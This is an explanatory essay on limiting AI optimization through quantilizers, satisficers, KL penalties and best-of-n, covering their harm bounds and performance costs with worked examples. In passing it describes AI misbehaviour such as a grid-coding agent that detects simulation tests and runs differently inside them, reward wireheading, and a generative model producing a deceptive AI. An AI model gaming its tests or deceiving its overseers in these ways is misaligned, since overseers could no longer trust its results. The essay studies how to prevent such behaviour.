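# What limiting an AI's optimization costs in performance, and whether competition would loosen the limits

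## Three ways to limit how hard an AI optimizes

An AI system that optimizes mildly pursues its goal without searching for the highest-scoring way to reach it. Researchers proposed mild optimization in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their operators want. Operators can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give a system a proxy score, a measurable objective that only approximates what they value. Some actions, called loopholes, earn a high proxy score in ways the operators would reject, and a system that searches harder for a high score is more likely to find a loophole.

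Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained the idea in *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. His example was a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer has reason to continue, because the world is uncertain and more effort can always make it slightly more probable that at least one car is pink. A modest goal is therefore not enough to make a system mild. An instruction to keep side effects low is not enough either, since a maximizer would push its measured side effects towards zero just as hard, and might exploit a subtle flaw in the measure to do so. Yudkowsky wanted mildness to be adjustable, and he thought of it as one safeguard among several.

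An optimization cap is an adjustable limit on how strongly a system selects for its score. Crude versions already exist. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues mention that computer game makers often restrict the search depth of AI opponents so that people enjoy playing against them. They also observe that many AI systems optimize mildly only because they lack the resources to do more, a protection that weakens as the systems improve.

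### A task with a flawed score

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that develops and maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Engineers working to that score would mostly fix faults. A program that recognises the simulation and runs differently inside it might also score well, but hardly any engineer would write one. An agent that searches all possible programs for the highest score would choose such a program if it scored even slightly higher than the alternatives. Incompetence limits the harm an agent can do. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone do serious damage.

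*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with the same structure. Its three possible language model outputs can stand in for three grid programs. Ordinary practice produces a good program 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a cheating one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who checked the proxy against ordinary work would find it reasonable, because the good program beats the mediocre one on both measures and the cheating one is rare. A maximizer of the proxy score always chooses the cheating program, which scores 0.02 higher than the good one on the proxy but has 0.5 less true value.

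### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 and developed it in a workshop paper for 2016, which MIRI's *New paper* announced. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in a reference set, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected proxy score, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. The fraction q is the quantile setting. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q falls towards zero, it approaches a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution contains, so lowering q loosens the limit on optimization.

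*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the result to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected any of the apples.

Taylor's guarantee makes this exact. Write p(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top slice, whose total probability is q, and scales up the rest until the probabilities again sum to one, which means dividing by q. Each action therefore ends with a probability of zero or of p(a)/q, except that an action straddling the edge of the slice gets something in between. In every case

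Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy score leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Expected harm under the quantilizer is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. Putting the larger quantity p(a)/q in place of Q(a) gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

Expected unmodelled harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, which is 10 times at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01. The proof holds for any harm, so the operators do not need to know what they left out of the score.

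Taylor also showed that no rule with the same protection achieves a higher expected proxy score. To give that protection, a rule must keep expected harm to at most 1/q times the base level, however the harm is distributed across actions. All the harm could come from a single action, so the rule must keep each action's probability at or below p(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the best expected score within that limit because it gives the top-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next action, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

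The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If engineers write a cheating program once in a million attempts, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 produces one at most once in ten thousand. If they write one in every fifty attempts, as in the three-program example, the bound at q = 0.01 exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The distribution also has to contain enough useful actions. Taylor and colleagues regard the main problem with quantilizers as finding a distribution where a random action from the top 1% would probably solve the task and a random action from the whole distribution would still be safe.

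A quantilizer could also do harm when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. The gains and losses may cancel on average, making the base distribution look harmless, but the quantilizer could multiply the losses without keeping the gains. MIRI lists such cases among the design's weaknesses, along with poor behaviour when the same agent makes repeated decisions. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work first appeared, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

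### The satisficer

A satisficer accepts any option whose proxy score reaches a set threshold. The concept comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon, who described it in 1956. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a version in which the agent takes the first action that exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold loosens the limit on optimization, because fewer ordinary actions qualify and the system has to search further for one that does.

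The threshold sets the minimum score a plan must reach but doesn't limit how far a plan can exceed it. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system instructed to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that plan would pass. Arbital adds that a plan to build a maximizer might also pass.

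A satisficer's safety therefore depends on the order in which it considers its options. If it draws them at random from a base distribution until one passes, it behaves exactly like a quantilizer whose q is the share of the base distribution that meets the threshold. In the three-program example, a threshold of 0.6 admits the good program and the cheat, which together make up 51% of ordinary practice, while a threshold of 0.63 admits only the cheat. A satisficer that uses a cleverer search is not equivalent to a quantilizer in this way, and the 1/q bound does not cover it.

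### The KL penalty and best-of-n

The cap most familiar to developers of language models is a term in training. A KL penalty charges a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model at an earlier stage. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, place the following objective at the heart of most alignment methods: choose the output distribution π that maximizes

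expected proxy score − (1/λ) × KL(π‖reference).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under π and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree. A larger λ penalizes departures from the reference model less, so it sets a looser limit. The solution multiplies each output's reference probability by e raised to the power λ times its proxy score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than e^λ times likelier than it was under the reference model. This ceiling is of the same kind as 1/q, but it can rise exponentially as λ increases.

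Nobody can compute this solution exactly for a real language model, because the rescaling requires summing over every possible continuation of a text. Developers approximate it by training, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the proxy score comes from a reward model fitted to people's judgments.

Best-of-n reaches a similar result without training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) defines it as generating n candidate responses and selecting the one that a reward model scores highest. A larger n limits optimization less. Of the methods in common use, best-of-n is the closest to a quantilizer. An output can be selected only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Expected unmodelled harm is therefore at most n times the base level, which is the same bound that a quantilizer has at q = 1/n.

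Best-of-n and quantilization can also be compared by their KL divergence from the reference distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites an upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, or about 1.4 for n = 10. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3.

Even so, best-of-n has a built-in bias that Khalaf and colleagues compare to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. The candidate with the top proxy score is often one whose score overstates its true value, and adding candidates creates more chances for this error. When selection becomes so strong that true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the result is called overoptimization.

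Applied to the three programs, the caps give these averages. The satisficer draws at random from ordinary practice until a program passes.

| Selection rule | Chance of the cheat | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice (no selection) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| Satisficer, threshold 0.6 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| KL penalty, λ = 50 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
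| Best-of-n, n = 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

### What a cap can cost

People who say that a cap reduces performance may mean any of three things, two of which the table already distinguishes. One is a lower proxy score. A cap can never raise the expected proxy score above the maximizer's, because the maximizer by definition has the highest. In the example, the quantilizer at q = 0.5 scores 0.019 lower than the maximizer, a loss of about 3%.

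The loss in true value is measured separately, and it can be negative, meaning that true value rises. The same quantilizer more than doubles true value, from 0.40 to 0.88. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes a similar argument about agents that can wirehead, or tamper with their own reward signal. A quantilizing agent of this kind may have to give up a large amount of observed reward, but its true reward may often be greater.

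Whether limiting optimization helps or hurts performance depends on whether the rare, high-scoring actions are really good. Suppose the third program were a brilliant repair that engineers seldom think of, with a true value of 0.95. The maximizer would then achieve 0.95 and the quantilizer at q = 0.5 only about 0.90. A cap depends only on probabilities and scores, so it limits the brilliant repair exactly as much as the cheat.

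Limiting optimization can also mean extra computing or delay. Best-of-n requires n full generations per answer, and a quantilizer that works by sampling needs on the order of 1/q draws to find one action in its top fraction q. Tightening the cap on either method, by lowering n or raising q, saves computation. But a capped system that must draw and score a hundred ordinary plans may well be slower than a system that searches directly for a good one. A satisficer can stop at the first acceptable option, which is quick if the threshold is low.

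The Google DeepMind paper expects quantilizers and satisficers to incur "a significant performance cost" because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and it does not expect them to be a cost-effective safety measure. It supports this with an argument rather than measurements, and acknowledges that most methods of this kind have not been tested in frontier AI systems. Marklund and colleagues reach a more favourable result in their mathematical model, where constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes. However, the right amount is hard to find. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on principle.

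How large the cost is, in each of its three senses, is therefore an open question, and the answer may differ between q = 0.1 and q = 0.0001. It is also unclear who would refuse to accept that cost. Developers see the proxy score immediately in test results and user ratings, but a loss of true value may take months to show. A cap that leaves everyone better off in the long run could still look like a disadvantage to a company comparing its product with a rival's, or to a customer who can loosen the setting.

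## How much performance a quantile setting gives up

The loss of proxy score is the easiest of these costs to calculate, because it depends only on q and the base distribution. A quantilizer's expected score is the average score within the top fraction q. Write S(u) for the score that a fraction u of the base distribution exceeds. The expected score is then

M(q) = (1/q) × ∫ S(u) du, with u running from 0 to q.

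This formula follows from the formal definition of the quantilizer in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). In the three-program example at q = 0.1, the cheating program fills 2 of the 10 percentage points and the good program fills the other 8, so the average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.624.

Let t = S(q) be the cutoff, the lowest score that still qualifies. Lowering q slightly removes the actions at the cutoff, and the average of the rest goes up. Differentiating M(q) shows by how much:

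dM / d ln(1/q) = M(q) − t.

Cutting q by 1% raises the expected score by about 1% of the gap between the average qualifying action and the lowest-scoring one. A strict cap therefore reduces performance only slightly if the best actions all score just above the cutoff, but by a lot if a few of them score far above the rest.

### Thin and heavy tails

The worked cases below are hypothetical. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The quantilizer's gain over the base average is φ(z)/q standard deviations, where z is the cutoff's distance above the average in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The gain is 1.755 standard deviations at q = 0.1, 2.665 at q = 0.01 and 3.367 at q = 0.001. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the quantilizer would average about 126, 140 and 151 at those settings.

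Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds another 0.91 standard deviations to the gain, and lowering it to 0.001 adds only 0.70 more. Each of these steps multiplies the harm bound by ten. Doubling the gain at q = 0.1 requires a q of about 0.0006, which makes the harm bound about 170 times as large.

Best-of-n does slightly worse than a quantilizer with the same bound, which fits Taylor's result that no rule with a quantilizer's protection has a higher expected score. The best of 10 normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.51.

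Now suppose that scores follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a minimum of 1, so that the share of actions scoring above x is 1/x². A quarter of actions score above 2, and one in a million scores above 1,000. The cutoff is 1/√q and the average score above it is 2/√q, which gives 6.3, 20 and 63 at the same three settings. Every tenfold cut in q multiplies the average score by about 3.2, no matter how small q already is.

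| Base distribution of scores | Base average | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| Normal, average 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1.755 | 2.665 | 3.367 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 2 | 6.3 | 20 | 63 |
| Harm bound, as a multiple of the base level | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

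How much performance a modest cap gives up depends on how heavy the upper tail is. Suppose a system capped at q = 0.01 competes with a rival that selects from the top one in a million, and so has a harm bound 10,000 times higher. If scores are normal, the rival gains 4.95 standard deviations and the capped system gets 54% of that gain. If scores follow the Pareto distribution, the rival averages 2,000 and the capped system averages 20, or 1% as much. Where scores have a ceiling, as on a test with a maximum mark, even a cap of q = 0.1 may give up almost nothing.

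How heavy a tail is also depends on the units of the score. A quantilizer uses scores only to rank actions, so if each action's outcome is certain, replacing every score with its logarithm doesn't change the quantilizer's behaviour. The logarithm of a Pareto score has a much thinner, exponential tail. In the Pareto case, tightening the cap from q = 0.001 to q = 0.1 gives up 90% of the average score but only 58% of the average logarithm. An investor who cares about total profit would therefore lose a larger share of what they value than one who cares about the growth rate.

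Since the most extreme actions are also the most suspect, the LessWrong post *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* raises the question of excluding them, and a comment on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles. By the formula for M(q), a system that takes the top 10% but leaves out the top 1% gains 1.65 standard deviations in the normal case, compared with 1.755 without the exclusion. In the Pareto case its average drops 24%, from 6.3 to 4.8. The harm bound gets slightly worse, at 11 times the base level, because the same probability is spread over fewer actions. The exclusion is worthwhile only if the operators have reason to think that loopholes cluster at the very top.

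### Setting q too high or too low

Quantilization works well if most actions in the top fraction q combine a high proxy score with low unmodelled harm. If high scores come only with high harm, no value of q will help, and the operators need a better proxy score.

Even with a reasonable proxy, q can be set too high or too low. If it is too high, the top fraction includes many mediocre actions, and the system performs poorly for no benefit. If it is too low, only the harmful actions remain. In the three-program example, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.02 raises the average proxy score slightly but leaves only the cheating program. *Embedded Agency* warns of this pattern, in which a looser setting seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

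An alternative rule picks at random among all actions that score within some margin of the best one, such as 10%. It drops mediocre actions however common they are, so it avoids the loss that comes from a large q. But it is more likely to keep only harmful actions. Among the three programs, a 10% margin includes the good program and the cheat, while a 2% margin includes only the cheat. The rule also has no fixed harm bound, because nobody knows in advance how much of the base distribution falls within the margin.

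Operators can also change the task so that a large q gives up less performance. They might give the grid agent well-tested repair tools and a score that stops rising once outages fall below a target. If engineers can describe one safe plan that meets the target, many similar plans probably exist, and an ordinary action from the top 10% may well be one of them. This relies on the engineers being right about their plan, which is easier when the problem is a routine repair than when nobody has solved it before.

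### Tasks that ordinary practice almost never solves

On a task that either succeeds or fails, if a fraction p of the base distribution succeeds, the quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q when q is larger than p, and always succeeds when q is p or less. For a task that engineers manage one time in five, q = 0.2 is enough to guarantee success, with a harm bound of five times the base level.

Suppose instead that the base distribution succeeds once in a trillion attempts. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer succeeds once in ten billion. To succeed reliably, it needs a q of about one in a trillion, which raises the harm bound to a trillion times the base level. If the base distribution leads to disaster even once in a trillion attempts, the bound allows disaster every time and no longer limits the risk.

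If the quantile q is set equal to p, the base rate of successes, the bound on the chance of a disaster is the base rate of disasters divided by p. The bound is therefore useful only if disasters are much rarer than successes. If successes happened once in a trillion attempts and disasters once in 10²⁰, the quantilizer would cause a disaster at most once in a hundred million attempts. But observation could hardly establish that disasters are so rare. Even to be 95% confident that they happen less than once in a trillion attempts, an operator would need to see about three trillion attempts without one.

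*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from models that imitate human text, similarly argues that a model that produces what a good person would do is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Both are improbable under the base distribution, and a quantilizer doesn't distinguish actions that are rare because they are difficult from those that are rare because they are terrible.

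The essay also objects to the amount of computing required. Each halving of q adds one bit of selection and doubles the number of samples needed. Setting q to 0.01 gives 6.6 bits and takes about 100 samples, while setting it to one in a trillion gives 40 bits and takes about a trillion samples. The essay concludes that this is probably a worse way to gain capability than training a larger model for longer. A reply to it points out that developers could do the sampling once and train a second model on the selected outputs. Each answer would then take less computing, but the harm bound would not improve, because the second model copies the quantilizer's distribution. The reply also says quantilizers suit tasks that do not require very strong selection.

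MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper mentions a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that might escape part of the trade-off. MIRI describes it as limiting the system's impact only within a chosen domain, which might let the system gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reports that its author could not find where the improvement comes from, because the variant seemed to lead to the same algorithm, and asks readers for an explanation.

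A system could also abandon the base distribution for problems of this kind. A commenter on the LessWrong question about the upper end accepts that this loses the usual guarantee, but points out that people wanted to leave the distribution in the first place, to cure cancer. The commenter suggests that some form of moderation might still bring benefits that researchers do not yet understand, but so far no bound supports this hope.

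### A hundred decisions in a row

Some tasks are unlikely to succeed only because they are long. If a project has 100 independent steps and engineers get each one right 76% of the time, they complete the project about once in a trillion attempts. Whether a quantilizer can do such a project safely depends on how it applies the cap and on how harm accumulates.

Suppose a system must make 100 independent decisions, each with normally distributed scores, and its operators accept a total harm bound of 100. If the system quantilizes each step separately, it can make any choice up to 1/q times as likely, and any sequence of choices up to (1/q)¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Keeping the second figure at 100 requires q¹⁰⁰ = 0.01, or q = 0.955. The system then rejects the worst 4.5% of options at each step and otherwise behaves as usual. This raises its average score by about 0.1 standard deviations per step,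 or 10 per-step standard deviations in total.

The system could instead quantilize whole plans at q = 0.01. Independent variations partly cancel, so the total score over 100 steps has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 per-step standard deviations. The top 1% of plans score on average 2.665 times that above the mean, a gain of about 27 per-step standard deviations. The harm bound is still 100. The gain is nearly three times larger because a plan with a few poor steps can still be in the top 1% if its other steps make up for them.

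The gap between whole-plan and stepwise quantilizing widens on longer tasks. Over 10,000 steps with the same total bound, whole-plan quantilizing gains about 267 per-step standard deviations, compared with about 16 for stepwise quantilizing.

Both calculations allow for any kind of harm, including harm that comes only from a particular combination of steps. If operators assume that total harm is the sum of the harms each step causes separately, quantilizing every step at q = 0.01 keeps the expected total harm within 100 times the base level. The system then gains 2.665 standard deviations at each of its 100 steps.

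| How the system applies the cap over 100 steps | Setting | Gain, in per-step standard deviations | Harm that the bound of 100 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To each step | q = 0.955 | about 10 | Any |
| To the whole plan | q = 0.01 | about 27 | Any |
| To each step | q = 0.01 | about 267 | Only harm that adds up step by step |

The assumption about how harm arises matters even more on the trillion-to-one project, where a quantilizer at q = 0.76 gets every step right. Its expected harm is at most 1.3 times that of ordinary practice if harm adds up step by step, but the bound remains a trillion times that of ordinary practice if harm can come from combinations of steps.

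Additive harm is a plausible assumption for a system that answers unrelated questions, but it can fail badly when the steps interact. For example, the grid agent might make 100 small changes to a program, where one particular combination of changes would let the program detect a simulation test. If an engineer would make each of those changes half the time, the full combination appears about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A quantilizer at q = 0.5 can double the probability of every change, so if each one scores slightly above its alternative, the agent produces the full combination every time, although no individual decision looks unusual. This is one way to understand the poor behaviour in repeated decisions that MIRI lists among the design's weaknesses.

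### Quantilizing whole plans

Whole-plan quantilizing needs no assumption about how harm adds up, but it is hard to compute. With 10 options at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans, far too many to list and rank. A system could instead sample about 100 plans and keep the best, but it would have to simulate each one to the end before taking its first action. If the world reacts to what the system does, each plan has to include a response to every possible development, and errors in the simulation build up from step to step.

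A maximizer can work backwards from the last step and find the best action in each situation without comparing complete plans. This method doesn't work for whole-plan quantilizing, because whether a mediocre action belongs to a top plan or a poor one depends on the other 99 actions.

Carey treated complete strategies as the actions and used recorded human play in place of a list of plans. The method ranks recordings by their total score and trains a model to imitate the best ones. This avoids simulation, but a strict selection leaves few examples. Carey's dataset for a video pinball game had 380 recordings, so the top 1% was about four games. The trained model only approximates the distribution that the guarantee describes, and can do worse.

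A system can also randomize once for an entire run. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a quantilizing agent looks for many states with an observed reward of at least δ, then picks one of them at random. If k of the m qualifying states have a false reward, the expected true reward of the chosen state is at least δ(1 − k/m). With a threshold of 0.9 and 10 false states among 1,000 qualifying states, this lower bound is 0.891. The average loss over time approaches zero when false states are a small share of all states. The method gives up little performance if good states are common, but it depends on knowing roughly how many states are false.

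Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, found a more general version that a computer can solve efficiently. Her setting is a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It has a fixed list of states and actions, a reward in each state, and known probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reference policy σ serves as the base distribution. Each state may also carry a hidden penalty. The operators know only a limit on the expected total penalty under the reference policy.

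Write Z(s) for the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later time counting for less. In the worst case, the entire hidden penalty falls on the state whose share has risen most compared with the reference policy. Kosoy's "quantilal" policy therefore maximizes

expected reward − η × max [ Z(s) / Zσ(s) ],

where the maximum runs over all states and η sets how heavily the hidden penalty counts. The ratio does the work of 1/q, but it limits the time spent in each state and not the probability of each plan. Suppose that the reference policy spends 90% of its time monitoring the grid, 9% repairing known faults and 1% overriding safety controls. A policy with a maximum ratio of 10 could spend up to 90% of its time on repairs, but no more than 10% on overrides.

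The calculation is manageable because the possible values of Z satisfy a set of linear equations, which balance the time flowing into each state against the time flowing out. *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy's follow-up, proves that an exact solution can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem, provided that the weight on later time shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The resulting policy bases each choice only on the current state, although the policy itself depends on where the system starts. It usually has to be partly random, which an ordinary optimal policy does not.

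So in principle, quantilizing a long task need not be much harder than optimizing it. The result relies on a version of the additive assumption, since the hidden penalties attach to individual states and add up over time. Harm from a combination of earlier choices counts only if the state records those choices. Recording 100 yes-or-no choices takes about 10³⁰ states, which is too many for an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states. Kosoy also assumed that the system already knows the transition probabilities and left learning them for later work.

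### A better base distribution

A quantilizer gives up less performance when its base distribution is better at the task. If scores are normally distributed, raising the base distribution's average by 0.91 standard deviations lets a quantilizer at q = 0.1 match the score that previously took q = 0.01. For the trillion-to-one task, a base distribution that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would raise the required q from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Developers could get a better base distribution by imitating experts instead of average workers or, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes, by asking a language model to write as an unusually capable person.

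The harm bound, however, is always 1/q times the harm in the current base distribution. If the old distribution leads to disaster once in a million attempts, the bound at q = 0.01 is one in ten thousand. With the improved distribution and q = 0.1, the bound falls to one in a hundred thousand if the base rate of disaster stays the same. If the improved distribution leads to disaster ten times as often, the bound is one in ten thousand again. If it does so a hundred times as often, the bound is one in a thousand, which is worse than the old system's.

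There are reasons to expect some increase. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a model that writes as a brilliant biologist and invents a valuable technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. It notes that any increase in human capability brings this problem. With language models, a request for an extremely capable and well-meaning person might also produce a deceptive AI that imitates one. The essay predicts that such cases become more likely as q falls and the quantilizer draws on less typical outputs. One of the replies argues that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger concern than the statistical trade-off between safety and selection. That seems right here, because we know the factor 1/q exactly but not the base rate it multiplies.

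A base distribution can also be too accurate. The quantilizer's gain is proportional to the spread of scores, and a near-perfect model of one engineer might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving almost nothing to select from at any value of q. Developers could restore some variety by changing details of the situation, such as the order in which the engineer sees the options. Most of these changes would be harmless, but some would only add mistakes.

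Another reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training the model repeatedly on its own outputs so that its typical performance gradually improves. If each round keeps the best 10% of the previous distribution, three rounds leave the top 0.1% of the original one. If performance is normally distributed, the average gain is 3.367 standard deviations and the harm bound is 1,000, the same as for a single quantilizer at q = 0.001. The process can do better only if the model learns to take actions that the original distribution never contained, and the original guarantee gives no bound for those actions.

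## What a satisficing threshold gives up, and what it saves

Herbert Simon recommended satisficing because search takes resources. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he questioned traditional theory's "economic man", who knows nearly all his options and can calculate the best one. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains that real people must spend resources to learn about their alternatives and cannot know many of the consequences, so they settle for less than the maximum. Computer scientists met the same problem. In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, Hansson and Mayer (2013) observe that finding the shortest path to a goal takes exponential time in most applications, and that users prefer a satisfactory solution they can get quickly.

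Whether this saving is worthwhile depends on how much the decision-maker knows. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) survey more than 60 years of research and conclude that satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing under risk, where people know the probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where they don't. An AI system with a flawed proxy score arguably operates under uncertainty, because although it may calculate the score precisely, its operators don't know how closely the score tracks true value.

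### Drawing until something passes

A satisficer that draws actions at random from the base distribution until one passes acts like a quantilizer whose q is the pass rate, and a short sum shows why. The system takes a particular passing action a on draw number k if the first k − 1 draws fail and the next one is a, which has probability (1 − q)^(k−1) × p(a). Adding this up over every possible k gives

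p(a) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = p(a)/q.

A quantilizer gives the action the same probability, so the 1/q harm bound carries over.

The average number of draws is also 1/q, which is 10, 100 and 1,000 for thresholds at the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. Moving from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile multiplies both the average computing and the harm bound by 100. Individual runs vary widely: at the 99th percentile, more than a third need over 100 draws, and about one in twenty needs 300 or more.

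The link between computing and safety holds for any rule that draws from the base distribution, uses the draws so far to decide when to stop, and outputs one of them. Expected unmodelled harm is at most the base level times the average number of draws, just as it is at most the base level times n for best-of-n. Any method that reaches the same quality with fewer draws therefore saves computing and tightens this bound.

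Operators fix q in advance for a quantilizer, so its harm bound is the same on every task while the quality varies. A satisficer's fixed threshold guarantees the quality, but its harm bound depends on the pass rate, which is low on hard tasks. If no action passes, the search never ends. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a standard learning agent that keeps trying actions at random until the average reward of one of them exceeds its target, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that exploration does not settle when the target is too high.

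Operators can prevent this by limiting how many actions the system may draw. If one action in 1,000 passes and the limit is 100 draws, the harm bound never exceeds 100, but the system finds a passing action only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, it must report failure or return the best action it has found.

### How the cost of a draw sets the threshold

Simon's argument suggests a way to choose the threshold: stop when further search would cost more than it is likely to gain. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply this to language models through the Pandora's Box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. In the version they use, a person pays a cost c to open each of a series of identical boxes, finds a random prize v in each, and can stop at any time with the best prize so far. The optimal rule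 is to stop once a prize reaches the value τ that satisfies

average of max(v − τ, 0) = c.

The left side is the average gain from opening one more box when the best prize so far is worth τ. When c falls, τ rises by an amount that depends on the tail of the score distribution. These hypothetical cases show the effect, with c in the same units as the score.

| Distribution of scores | Pass rate at the optimal threshold | Harm bound at c = 0.01 | Harm bound at c = 0.0001 |
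|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | √(2c) | 7 | 71 |
| Exponential, average 1 | c | 100 | 10,000 |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | c² | 10,000 | 100 million |

An operator who follows this rule loosens the cap whenever computing gets cheaper, without deciding to accept more risk. The effect is largest for heavy-tailed scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that heavy tails call for more cautious selection because reward models can be badly wrong at the extremes.

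The rule goes wrong because c includes the cost of computing but not the unmodelled harm. Since the harm bound equals the average number of draws, an operator could correct this by adding the base harm to c. With uniform scores and a base harm of 0.01 per action, the corrected rule would allow a bound of only 7, even if computing were free. The hard part would be estimating the base harm.

### Experiments with language models

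Kalayci and colleagues tested their rule on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They used 200 prompts from AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, two collections of requests to AI assistants. They generated 960 responses for each combination of prompt and models, then replayed them in 100 random orders. Their program was not given the distribution of scores in advance, so it estimated the upper tail from the responses already drawn. With the same average number of draws, it beat fixed best-of-n in more than 54% of comparisons for most settings of the penalty per draw.

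A variant of the method lets the operator specify what is good enough, relative to the 99th percentile of the model's own responses. For all but the lowest targets, it matched the quality of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer generations, and the reduction was largest at the strictest targets. The harm bound falls by the same proportion. However, the experiment measured quality by the reward model's score, so the results show how stopping early affects that proxy but not how it affects true value.

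In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also checked whether answers were correct. Their system starts with three answers, updates its estimate of the score distribution after each new one, and stops when another answer is not worth the computation, or when it reaches 32 answers. The table gives its accuracy on competition mathematics.

| Model | One answer | Best of 32 | Adaptive stopping | Average draws with adaptive stopping |
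|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

Adaptive stopping kept 89–96% of the improvement from best-of-32 while drawing between a sixth and a half as many answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended instructions, it kept 81–90% of the improvement in win rate. Some of the saving may not depend on adaptive stopping, since the first few extra answers usually help most and a fixed best-of-7 might also have done well.

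A later simulation in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) suggests that the practical saving may be much smaller. It used the same four language models and prompt collections with three reward models, and measured an answer's quality by its rank among the model's possible answers. In theory, a system that draws one answer at a time can match the average rank of best-of-40 with 20.5 draws on average, a saving of 48.75%. Its pass rate is then one in 20.5, so the harm bound also falls by about half.

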